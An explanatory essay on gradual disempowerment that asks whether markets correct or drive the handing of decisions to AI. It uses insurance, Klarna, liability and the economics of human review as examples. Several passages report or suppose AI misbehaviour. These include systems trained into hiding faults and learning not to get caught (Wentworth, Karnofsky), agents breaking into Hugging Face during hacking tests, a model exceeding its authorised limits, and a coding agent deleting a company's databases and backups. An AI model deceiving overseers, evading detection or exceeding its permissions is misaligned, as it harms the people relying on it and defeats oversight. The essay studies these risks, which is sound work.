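# Do markets correct or drive the gradual loss of human control to AI?

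## What is gradual disempowerment, and why does the role of markets matter?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's ability to steer the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in these systems, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). Until then, most work on large-scale AI risk had dealt with people misusing AI and AI systems abruptly seizing power.

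An insurance company that assesses claims for damaged cars might start by having its staff use an AI system to draft letters. Claims handlers still read each file, decide whether to pay and correct the letter, but they get through more files in a day. The company then has the system recommend decisions too. Handlers mostly agree with the recommendations, so managers give them less time per file. A year later the system settles ordinary claims by itself, and handlers see only the appeals. Every step saves money, and customers get their answers sooner. Nobody in the company set out to give up control over who gets paid. But to reverse the last step, the company would have to hire and train people for a job it had eliminated, while its rivals kept spending less per claim.

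Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, whether or not a person checks the result. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which delegation spreads through a whole society. A financial firm's AI system beats human traders, politicians win elections with AI advisers, and their competitors copy them. Later, a company's share price falls when its board tries to overrule its AI system's advice, and officials find that they do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Human influence shrinks as this happens, meaning that people have less power to change what an economy or institution does through work, spending, voting, ownership or refusal.

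Discussions of AI risk often distinguish scenarios by how fast AI improves. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over years before it far exceeds human ability. In a fast takeoff, AI reaches that level in months or less, with little warning. Gradual disempowerment is mostly a slow-takeoff scenario because it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, only AI that keeps improving and spreads because it is useful. But takeoff speed doesn't determine who is in control, so a country could also hand its institutions over to AI bit by bit after a fast takeoff.

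The speed of AI takeoff matters to people who decide where research effort should go, because it affects how neglected a problem is, meaning how little work it receives now or will receive by default. 80,000 Hours, for example, looks for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. One more researcher adds much more to a problem that nobody works on than to one that thousands of engineers have a commercial reason to solve. A slow takeoff gives companies and governments years to find reasons to work on a problem.

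The insurance example involves no crime and no malfunction, so it is hard to fit into the older categories of AI risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) identified this gap in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time divided the risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, meaning the incentives and the often competitive setting in which people build and use a technology. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent account, which historians still debate, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so contributed to the outbreak and scope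 of the war.

They also used the example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. An accident can therefore have structural causes, so the three categories overlap.

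Structural risk is harm that comes from the incentives and setting in which people use AI, rather than from one malicious user or one faulty system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the practical sign of such a risk is that changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce it. The insurance company is an example, because a manager who refused to automate claims would change little if every other insurer went ahead.

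### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims about large societal systems, chiefly the economy, the state and culture.

1. These systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it. The claim is a modest one: Kulveit and colleagues do not say that present societies are just, or that they satisfy everyone.
2. People keep the systems in line in two ways. They act on purpose, for example when they vote or choose what to buy, and they also have a hold on the systems simply because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
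3. As the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of hold weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. A media company that lives on attention, to take a case from 80,000 Hours, could use AI to make its content more addictive.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company that grows richer by replacing its workers can spend part of the gain on lobbying for rules that let it replace more.
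6. If the drift goes far enough, and especially if it happens in several systems together, people lose the power to command resources or influence outcomes. In the end they may be unable to secure their own survival. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to deceive or disobey anyone. Each system may do exactly what its owner asks while the economy as a whole moves away from what people want, so Kulveit and colleagues think making individual AI systems obedient will not be enough.

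*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presented the argument again that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main venues for AI research. The argument is still conceptual. It is supported by economic reasoning, history and comparisons, such as the one with states that can ignore their citizens because they live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues ran no experiments and did not estimate the probability of the outcome. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely it is.

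The third claim matters most to the argument. Workers whom nobody needs clearly lose their leverage as workers, but it is less clear why they should also lose their leverage as voters or customers, since the unemployed can still vote and shop. The answer depends on how the two kinds of influence in the second claim are related.

### Explicit and implicit influence

Explicit influence is influence that people exert on purpose. In politics they vote, petition and protest. In the economy they boycott a company, go on strike, buy products that fit their values, avoid certain employers or give money to a cause.

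People can exert implicit influence without intending to. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. People in rich countries can buy one whenever they like because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them looking after their own interests, keep a long supply chain going. The chain serves customers because they have money, which they have mainly because they can do useful work. States also depend on people. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the need for an educated workforce and a motivated army has historically given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

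Much explicit influence depends on implicit influence. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott hurts a company only if the people boycotting have money to withhold, which most people get from work. Voting is harder to explain this way, because a vote keeps its legal force when the voter loses a job. The argument there depends on the state's incentives. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and polices the streets with machines has less to fear from ignoring an election result or stripping elected offices of their power.

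Implicit influence has never guaranteed decent treatment. The owners of estates and plantations needed serfs and slaves, yet treated them terribly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies dependent on human labour have done abhorrent things. They claim only that this dependence set a limit, because a society that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. Retired people in rich democracies supply little labour but keep their votes, their income and a good deal of political attention, which suggests that explicit influence can outlast a person's usefulness as a worker. But today's pensioners live among employed relatives and in states that depend on employed taxpayers, so their example is weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone is useful as a worker.

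The United States economy still depends heavily on people as consumers and workers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, so human wants direct most of the demand. They put the share of GDP that pays for labour at around 60% and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century, so human work makes up much of the supply.

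Consumer spending still makes up more than two-thirds of the American economy, and high-income households are leading that spending, according to Head Topics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026), a Japanese news item on US GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

Labour's share looks less stable than it did. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farming and government, at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The November release put the third quarter at 53.0%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This was another record low, so the agency had presumably revised the earlier figure upward. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the share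 peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960. On a broader measure, pay and benefits fell from about 58% of all income earned in the country in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*.

These series count different things, so the gap between the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give and the Bureau's 53% does not show a decline. Labour's share has fallen within each official series, but most of the fall came too early for AI to explain it. In the series that Phillips charted, the share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, and firms had no AI systems fit to make decisions until long after that. Hindustan Times reports that economists blame the fall on cheaper computing, globalisation, the growth of very large and productive companies, and weaker unions. The figures do show that spending can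 hold up while labour's share shrinks, because households also live on shares, savings and other property. As that happens, people who own such assets gain more of the influence that comes from buying.

### Where markets come in

Economists judge markets by Pareto efficiency, which is a narrower standard than what people usually mean by success. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose one child has an apple and would rather have a pear, while another has a pear and would rather have an apple. Swapping would make both better off, so the outcome is Pareto efficient only after they swap. The standard does not depend on how evenly the fruit is divided. If one child had all the fruit and wanted all of it, that would be efficient too.

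A market failure occurs when free exchange produces an outcome that is not Pareto efficient. In the used car market, for example, buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer only an average price, so owners of good cars decline to sell, and sales that would have benefited both sides never happen.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. When a dye factory dumps its waste into a river, for example, fishermen downstream catch fewer fish. Externalities are a common source of market failure because buyers and sellers have no reason to count costs that others bear.

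The insurance company example may not involve any such failure. The company saves money, customers get quicker service, and the handlers lose their wages. A market could in principle meet the economist's standard while people's influence shrank.

Some people expect markets to help. They argue that in a slow takeoff, problems appear early, while AI systems are still weak enough to fix. Customers reject bad products, firms lose money on them, and governments write rules. Gradual problems therefore attract commercial and public effort, and are less neglected than those of a fast takeoff. 80,000 Hours lists a related objection, that if humanity avoids the other risks from AI, advanced AI systems will help it deal with this one. The reply is that commerce produces gradual disempowerment. The insurer's shareholders profit from the delegation and its customers like the result, so more commercial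 effort means better claims software and fewer human handlers.

That reply conflates two claims, that markets fail to stop disempowerment and that markets cause it. Either can be true without the other. A defence ministry may hand decisions to AI because a rival's forces react at machine speed. Markets would then have failed to stop the change but not caused it, since no customer asked for it. Or competition may push banks to let AI make lending decisions, and customers who dislike the result may move to banks that kept their staff. The market would then have both caused the loss of control and reversed it.

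The two claims also need different evidence. Showing that markets fail to stop disempowerment requires evidence that the loss of human influence does not impose a cost on buyers and investors that they would pay to avoid. To show that markets cause it, one needs evidence that firms would delegate less to AI if competition were weaker or the savings smaller. The remedies differ too. If markets merely fail to stop the process, a government can add the missing check and may meet little resistance. If they drive it, every restriction gives somebody a reason to get round it, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that this incentive grows with the value lost to the restriction.

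Kulveit and colleagues make both claims. They expect competition to drive the loss of human control, because companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind rivals that give AI more authority. They also expect displaced workers to have less to spend, which would reduce the buying power that might have corrected the trend. This second claim depends on wages being most people's main income, so broad share ownership or generous public payments would weaken it.

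By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news, mostly in its causal form. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* explained it with an invented manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose chief executive wants to keep the staff but whose competitor has bought robots. The robots are faster and cheaper than people and never make mistakes, and most customers want the cheapest hammer regardless of who makes it. Under those assumptions, Hammer Co. has to replace its staff. In practice, though, AI systems do make mistakes, and customers sometimes care who makes what they buy.

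## When do markets correct AI problems on their own?

Companies often fix faults in their products without anybody forcing them to. Customers return kettles that leak, and the manufacturer changes the design because refunds cost money. Optimists about a slow takeoff expect companies to fix AI's early faults in the same way.

### The case for expecting correction

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in April 2022, mainly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In a fast takeoff, he argued, the risk of AI seizing power never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, AI becomes a huge business first. Companies run into many of the same problems in systems too weak to threaten anyone's survival, and they put far more people to work on them than the safety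 field ever could.

Shlegeris thought companies would adopt simple versions of several safety techniques without encouragement. One is adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a system misbehave and then train it to handle them better. Another is using existing AI systems to help people check the answers of new ones. Safety researchers had written careful proposals for this, but he had come to think that any company with a question-answering product would think of the basic idea itself. He was less sure that companies would develop the techniques as far as possible, so he advised safety researchers to work out which parts of the problem industry would leave undone. The Global Priorities Project had earlier made a similar forecast, that much more safety work would be done in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

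In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, extended the argument from companies to society as a whole. He objected to the assumption, common in stories about AI disaster, that humanity will pay no attention until it is too late. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, the British government had held an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction, all while AI's economic effects were still tiny. Barnett thought progress in language models had prompted this reaction, rather than any special push by people who were already worried. He expected rules to tighten as AI improved, and put the probability at 60–90% that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

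Critics replied that people worried about AI risk deserved much of the credit and that the trend could stall or reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But Barnett's argument rests on AI's abilities growing over years and in plain view, not on one order. That gives people time to see failures and study them. He also named a problem that society might not solve by default, value drift, in which the values that future AI systems act on could move away from human ones over a long period. This is the closest he came to discussing gradual disempowerment.

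Some evidence from ordinary business supports the view that markets correct AI problems. McDonald's tested AI drive-through ordering for three years, then dropped it after mistakes that included an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports this case and an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives. Only one in four of their AI projects had delivered the promised return, and only 16% had spread across the whole company. Firms can evidently tell when an AI system works poorly, and many then go no further with it.

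### Problems that customers do not see

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, told Shlegeris that a slow takeoff would not make the danger more obvious, because companies would train their systems in ways that conceal it. He was referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and the system is trained to give answers that get high ratings. A wrong answer that looks right to the rater earns the same reward as a right one. Hidden faults don't make a product look worse, so the products that seem best will tend to come from training that hides faults.

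Shlegeris answered with the example of Facebook's news feed. He said most machine learning researchers agree that its algorithm pursues clicks in a way people are somewhat unhappy about, and that they think so largely because they have used it. He expected people to notice slight misalignment in other AI systems by using them too. Users did complain about a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, and OpenAI withdrew it. Shlegeris also expected small AI catastrophes to make the larger risk easier to see.

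Wentworth agreed that Facebook has a commercial reason to change a feed that makes users unhappy, and he recalled that it had done so. It has much less reason to act if the feed shows people only opinions they already hold, because users see what they want to see. Even this problem is fairly visible, because people can see what the feed does to others, and Wentworth thought public pressure had pushed Facebook to address it too. He worried more about problems that nobody notices, or that people notice without connecting them to the feed. Companies have a reason to work on a problem only until customers stop seeing it. He added that fixes can create subtler problems. If Facebook fights misinformation by promoting official sources, and those sources share a mistake, the mistake becomes harder to spot.

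Wentworth couldn't name a widely recognised example of a fully hidden problem, and he pointed out that there could hardly be one, which makes his claim hard to test. The claim also overlooks researchers whose job is to find what customers miss. No smoker could tell from his own life that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but epidemiologists could by comparing thousands of smokers with non-smokers. So a harm that no single customer can see may still show up in statistics, as long as somebody collects them and some people remain unexposed. If every school or bank adopted similar AI systems at about the same time, researchers would have no comparison group.

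Other people in the discussion doubted that industry's repairs would help much later on. The engineers of a self-driving car might add a thousand small patches, such as a built-in preference for looking at street signs, that would be useless in a different kind of system. Even a slow takeoff would not leave enough time for correction if the necessary research took a year longer than the takeoff.

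Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) describes a hypothetical scenario in which early success at fixing AI problems misleads people. Companies sell AI systems for customer service that sometimes give false information about products or say offensive things. The companies train the systems to behave better, the failures become rare, and some people conclude that the market will keep AI safe because unsafe products don't sell. Later systems are far more capable, and some of them fake research data or steal money. The companies train against each offence they discover. Detected incidents fall steeply, and managers take this as proof of safety, although detected incidents would also fall if the systems had learned not to get caught.

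Karnofsky uses his scenario to illustrate the danger, not to argue that it will happen, so it can't establish how likely hidden misbehaviour is. But it shows why a falling number of complaints is weak evidence. The scenario also requires AI systems with dangerous aims of their own. Wentworth's reply applies even without such aims, so it matters more for gradual disempowerment, where every system may do exactly what its owner asks.

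### The conditions for correction

A company has a commercial reason to correct a fault when leaving it alone would cost more than repairing it. Harm to other people doesn't enter that comparison by itself. It first has to become a loss for the company, and this happens only under certain conditions:

1. The fault harms someone who can withhold money from the company or sue it.
2. That person notices the harm.
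3. He or she can name the AI system as the cause.
4. The repair costs the company less than the harm does.

A company's loss from an AI problem is roughly the number of people harmed, times the share who notice, times the share of those who blame the right cause, times the money each of them can take away. In an invented example, a shop's chatbot misinforms 1,000 customers a month. If 30% of them notice, half of those blame the chatbot, and each takes away $200 of business, the shop loses $30,000 a month. It would save money by paying an extra $20,000 a month for a chatbot that made no such mistakes. If only 5% notice, the loss drops to $5,000 and the shop keeps its current chatbot, which still misinforms 1,000 customers a month. The shop can also reduce its loss by making the mistakes harder to notice, and it has a reason to do so whenever that is cheaper than preventing them. This is Wentworth's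 point in terms of money. Publicity can increase the loss, since a customer who posts the mistake online may cost the shop far more than $200.

A mistake by Air Canada's chatbot passes these tests. The chatbot told a customer about a refund policy it had made up, and he could point to what it had said. Ivanova reports that the airline argued it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's actions but still had to pay him $880. The sum was small, but any airline could work out what the mistake would cost if a chatbot repeated it to thousands of passengers.

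People and companies harmed by an AI product can seek damages even if they aren't its customers. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because AI-written summaries in Google's search engine contained a false claim that the state attorney general had sued it. The company says this cost it $25 million in sales in 2024, according to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article on AI insurance. Wolf River could identify the cause because customers cancelled contracts after seeing the claim. If they had hired a different installer without explaining why, the company would have lost sales without knowing whom to sue.

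### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an AI assistant for customer service at the start of 2024. According to Klarna's announcement, carried in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers rated it as highly as human agents, sent 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11. The company expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024). Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried it, was less impressed, finding that it recited the company's documents accurately and soon passed him to a person.

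In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. The change was small, though news reports treated it as a reversal. Ivanova found that Klarna had two new freelance agents. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company otherwise still didn't replace employees who left, and called it "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski hoped the freelance scheme would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Even at full size, the scheme would therefore mostly have replaced some human agents with others.

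Klarna kept giving work to AI. By November 2025, according to Siemiatkowski, the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, and he didn't think hiring was the right approach (Observer, *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report*, 2025). A few months later, he expected the workforce, which had been around 7,000 in 2022, to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 (Entrepreneur, *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*). In November 2026, the company announced another assistant, which shops, makes bookings and handles returns for customers. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* describes customers as "firmly in control" of it. Only a small group of early users has access so far.

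The poor service met the conditions for correction fairly well. Customers experienced it directly, knew which company was responsible and could pay some other way, and hiring a few freelance agents cost Klarna little. It isn't clear how much pressure customers applied. Siemiatkowski gave no figure for lost business, and he may have acted to protect the brand before many customers left. Klarna had also reported that the assistant's satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. An average score can hide poor service to a minority of customers with difficult problems, so a company relying on it could miss the fault.

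Klarna's shrinking workforce prompted no similar correction. It did not obviously harm customers, and Klarna presented it to investors as an achievement, citing revenue per employee of $1.24 million, 3.6 times the 2022 level. The company made human agents easier to reach for customers who wanted them, but it kept delegating work to AI.

### Insurers and liability

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk before anyone gets hurt. An insurer that expects to cover an AI system's mistakes has a reason to charge careless users more or insist on safeguards. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers selling special AI policies often run simulations to estimate how frequently a system will go wrong. These policies therefore involve something like an audit by a firm with its own money at stake.

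Most cover for AI doesn't yet work like this. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither mention nor exclude them. Silent cover can weaken a company's incentive to be careful, because the insurer bears much of the loss and the premium need not depend on how much the company delegates to AI.

Insurers began to change this in late 2025. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet (*The coverage gap*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text and images. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal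 and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability coverage (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*). By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions they file, and many AI losses still fall under traditional policies. For example, Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says a company's employment practices insurance may cover discrimination against applicants by an AI hiring tool. Insurers that cover cyberattacks now even confirm in writing that they will pay for security failures caused by AI.

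But such cover may be small or may not apply. A $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article. It describes how a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's live databases and their backups in nine seconds in April 2026. Insurers generally write cyber policies for losses caused by an intruder, but the agent used valid credentials, so a company in that position may have no claim.

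Insurance exclusions for AI can make correction more likely. A company that pays for its chatbot's mistakes out of its own funds has more reason to check the chatbot than one whose insurer pays. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, calls the exclusions a "backward step" that will lead to uncertainty and disputes. It told insurers that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. Marsh acts for the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad. But it is right about the uncertainty, because a company that can't tell whether its policy covers AI can't judge well what its AI risks will cost.

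Insurance works worst for the largest losses. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy for AI errors that pays at most $50 million. Insurers who specialise in AI told The Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies are accumulating potential liabilities of tens, possibly hundreds, of billions of dollars. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used AI model. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI losses could build up across different kinds of insurance. The threat of a lawsuit also stops working beyond a certain size of loss, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A disaster that would cost ten times its assets threatens it with no greater loss than one that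 would just bankrupt it.

Liability insurers respond to harms for which somebody can claim compensation, such as an AI system injuring a worker or leaking a customer's data. But if a company's staff gradually lose their say over its decisions, there is usually no claim to insure against.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers also held back their own work after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted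 outside tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

These decisions show that conspicuous failures can lead companies to accept delays in a very competitive business. It is harder to tell how much the market was responsible. Customers can't have abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had not released it to them. OpenAI may have expected them to object, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. If so, demand had an effect before any sale. Legal risk is another possible reason. Hugging Face, an outside company, had suffered a break-in, and OpenAI and Anthropic were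 both planning to sell shares to the public, which brings demands for disclosure. Bloomberg Law notes that Anthropic's share-offering documents warn investors about models that get round network restrictions and give themselves permissions.

The companies' safety policies may have mattered more than pressure from customers or courts. A firm that has promised to stop when its models behave dangerously can do so without waiting for a customer or a judge. But such a promise isn't a market check, and the firm can rewrite it. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence how much each motive mattered, so the pauses don't show that customers alone would have stopped the companies.

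### Which problems pass

Markets are best at correcting product defects. The person harmed is paying for the product or has a legal claim, the damage appears soon and is easy to trace, and the company can afford to repair it. Examples include a chatbot that invents refund policies and a coding agent that deletes its owner's databases. Shlegeris's forecast looks sound for such defects, including some real alignment problems, because a company that sells agents needs them to follow instructions.

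Correcting these defects doesn't necessarily keep people in charge. A bank that doesn't trust an AI system to follow its lending rules has to pay staff to check the system's decisions. Once the developer fixes the errors the staff used to catch, the bank has less reason to keep paying people to check. Market pressure that makes AI systems more reliable can therefore also lead companies to delegate more to them.

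## Why do firms hand more decisions to AI, and how far has it gone?

Better accuracy is one reason for firms to stop checking an AI system, but they have others. Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures to delegate: competition, the low cost of copying AI labour, lighter rules for AI than for workers, and falling investment in human skills.

### Four pressures to delegate

Competition can reward firms that let AI make decisions as well as carry them out. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. Suppose a retailer's managers approve every price change and so set new prices once a day, while a rival's AI system adjusts prices every few minutes. If the system sets good prices, the managers' approval costs the retailer sales as well as salaries. But frequent changes also make the rival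 lose money faster when the system sets bad prices.

AI labour is also cheap to copy. A bank that needs 100 more loan officers has to recruit and train them, and good judgement takes years to develop. Once the bank has one AI system that assesses loans well, it can run 100 copies for the cost of the computing. The copies work through the night, and the bank can update them all at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour businesses built on AI because such businesses can grow faster than those that depend on people. But the copies share any fault, so one mistaken rule can affect every applicant.

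Computing also costs money. About one in five respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text. The price per token has fallen, but customers' use of tokens has grown faster than the price has dropped.

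Employers also face rules and taxes on human labour that don't apply to AI systems. They owe their workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions. An American employer pays 7.65% of most wages in payroll taxes, or $3,825 a year on a salary of $50,000. Ordinary law still applies to companies that use AI, as the Air Canada case showed, so Kulveit and colleagues overstated the difference when they wrote in January 2025 that AI systems operated in a "regulatory vacuum". Some rules also protect human jobs, such as those that require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription.

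Finally, firms and workers may stop investing in a skill before AI can replace it. A student who expects AI to translate contracts ten years from now has little reason to spend five years learning to do it. Good translators then become scarce and expensive, which gives firms more reason to use AI, even if it is still worse than a good translator.

A law firm that Anthropic interviewed had a milder form of this problem. AI wrote the first drafts of some documents, so junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting, according to Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese news item. In response, the firm had junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. Other firms can do the same, but they pay for the training and the lawyer may take the skill to a competitor, so each firm would prefer to hire lawyers trained elsewhere. If too few firms train juniors,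 fewer people will later have the experience to check what AI produces.

### Why human checking goes first

When AI makes the work around human checking cheaper, firms come under pressure to cut the checking too. Suppose a clerk takes 50 minutes to prepare a case and a supervisor takes 10 minutes to check it. Checking is a sixth of the labour. If AI then prepares the case in a few seconds, checking becomes nearly all of the remaining labour and delay, so a manager who wants further savings has little else to cut. According to MIT Sloan's summary of *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economist Christian Catalini, the cost of automation is falling steeply while the cost of human verification stays high.

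*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people's instructions, decisions or approval, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. An agent that never had to wait could in principle finish the same work in a fifth of the time.

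A hypothetical example shows when a company that uses AI to decide cases would stop checking the AI's decisions. A person can review each decision for $4. A missed error costs the company $500 and people outside it another $1,500. For simplicity, reviewers catch every error.

| AI's error rate | Average loss to the company that review prevents, per case | Average loss to everyone that review prevents, per case | Cost of review | What the company does |
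|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25.00 | $100.00 | $4 | Keeps the review |
| 0.5% | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4 | Drops the review |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $2.00 | $4 | Drops the review |

A review costs the company $4 and an error costs it $500, so the company keeps the review as long as the error rate is above 0.8%. An error costs the company and outsiders $2,000 in total, so for them together the review is worth paying for at any error rate above 0.2%. Between 0.2% and 0.8%, the company saves money by dropping the review, but the company and outsiders together would be better off keeping it.

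Outsiders can therefore lose more as the AI improves. At a 5% error rate, reviewers catch the errors and outsiders lose nothing, but at 0.5% nobody reviews the cases and outsiders lose an average of $7.50 per case.

A monopolist would have the same reason to drop the review. Competition matters when managers would rather keep the review, perhaps because they care about the outsiders. At an error rate of 0.5%, keeping it costs the company a net $1.50 per case. A monopolist that earns $20 a case can afford this, but a company whose rivals have pushed its profit down to $1 a case can't, unless its customers will pay extra for human review.

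The company's choice also depends on the law. If outsiders could recover their $1,500, the company would bear the whole $2,000 and keep the review until the error rate fell to 0.2%. But real reviewers miss errors. If they caught only half, and outsiders still couldn't recover their losses, the company would drop the review at 1.6% instead of 0.8%.

A sensible company might also review some cases and not others. Suppose the average error rate is 0.5% and four-fifths of the errors fall in the hardest tenth of cases. The error rate in that tenth is 4%, so review saves the company $20 for each $4 it spends. The company would keep reviewers for the hard cases and drop them for the rest. This weakens the claim that competition removes human checking altogether, although people would then check only one case in ten.

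Dropping the review can also be reasonable. At an error rate of 0.1%, each $4 review prevents only $2 of harm, so even a government that fully counted outsiders' losses would have no reason to require the review on that basis. The calculation leaves out that people would lose their say over the decisions.

### Paying people to stay alert

The example assumes that a company that pays for a review gets one, but a manager often can't tell whether a reviewer has read a case carefully or just clicked "approve". Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon analysed this problem in a 2025 model. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains their result, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Reviewers of a reliable system spend their effort on answers that are almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as the system improves.

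A simplified version with invented figures shows the logic. Suppose a reviewer considers the effort of reading a case carefully equivalent to losing $4, and the company pays her a bonus for every case in which no error later comes to light. If she approves a case without reading it, she loses the bonus only when the case contains an error. At an error rate of 5%, she needs a bonus of $80 to read carefully, because a 5% chance of losing $80 is an expected loss of $4. At 0.5%, she needs $800. The company would pay that bonus on nearly every case to prevent errors that cost it an average of $2.50 per case.

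Lapses in reviewers' attention are harder to detect than the problem in the table, where the company openly drops the review and anyone who asks can find out. When attention lapses, the company can still tell customers and regulators that a person approves every decision. It may eventually decide that its reviewers add nothing and remove them, or it may keep them as people to blame.

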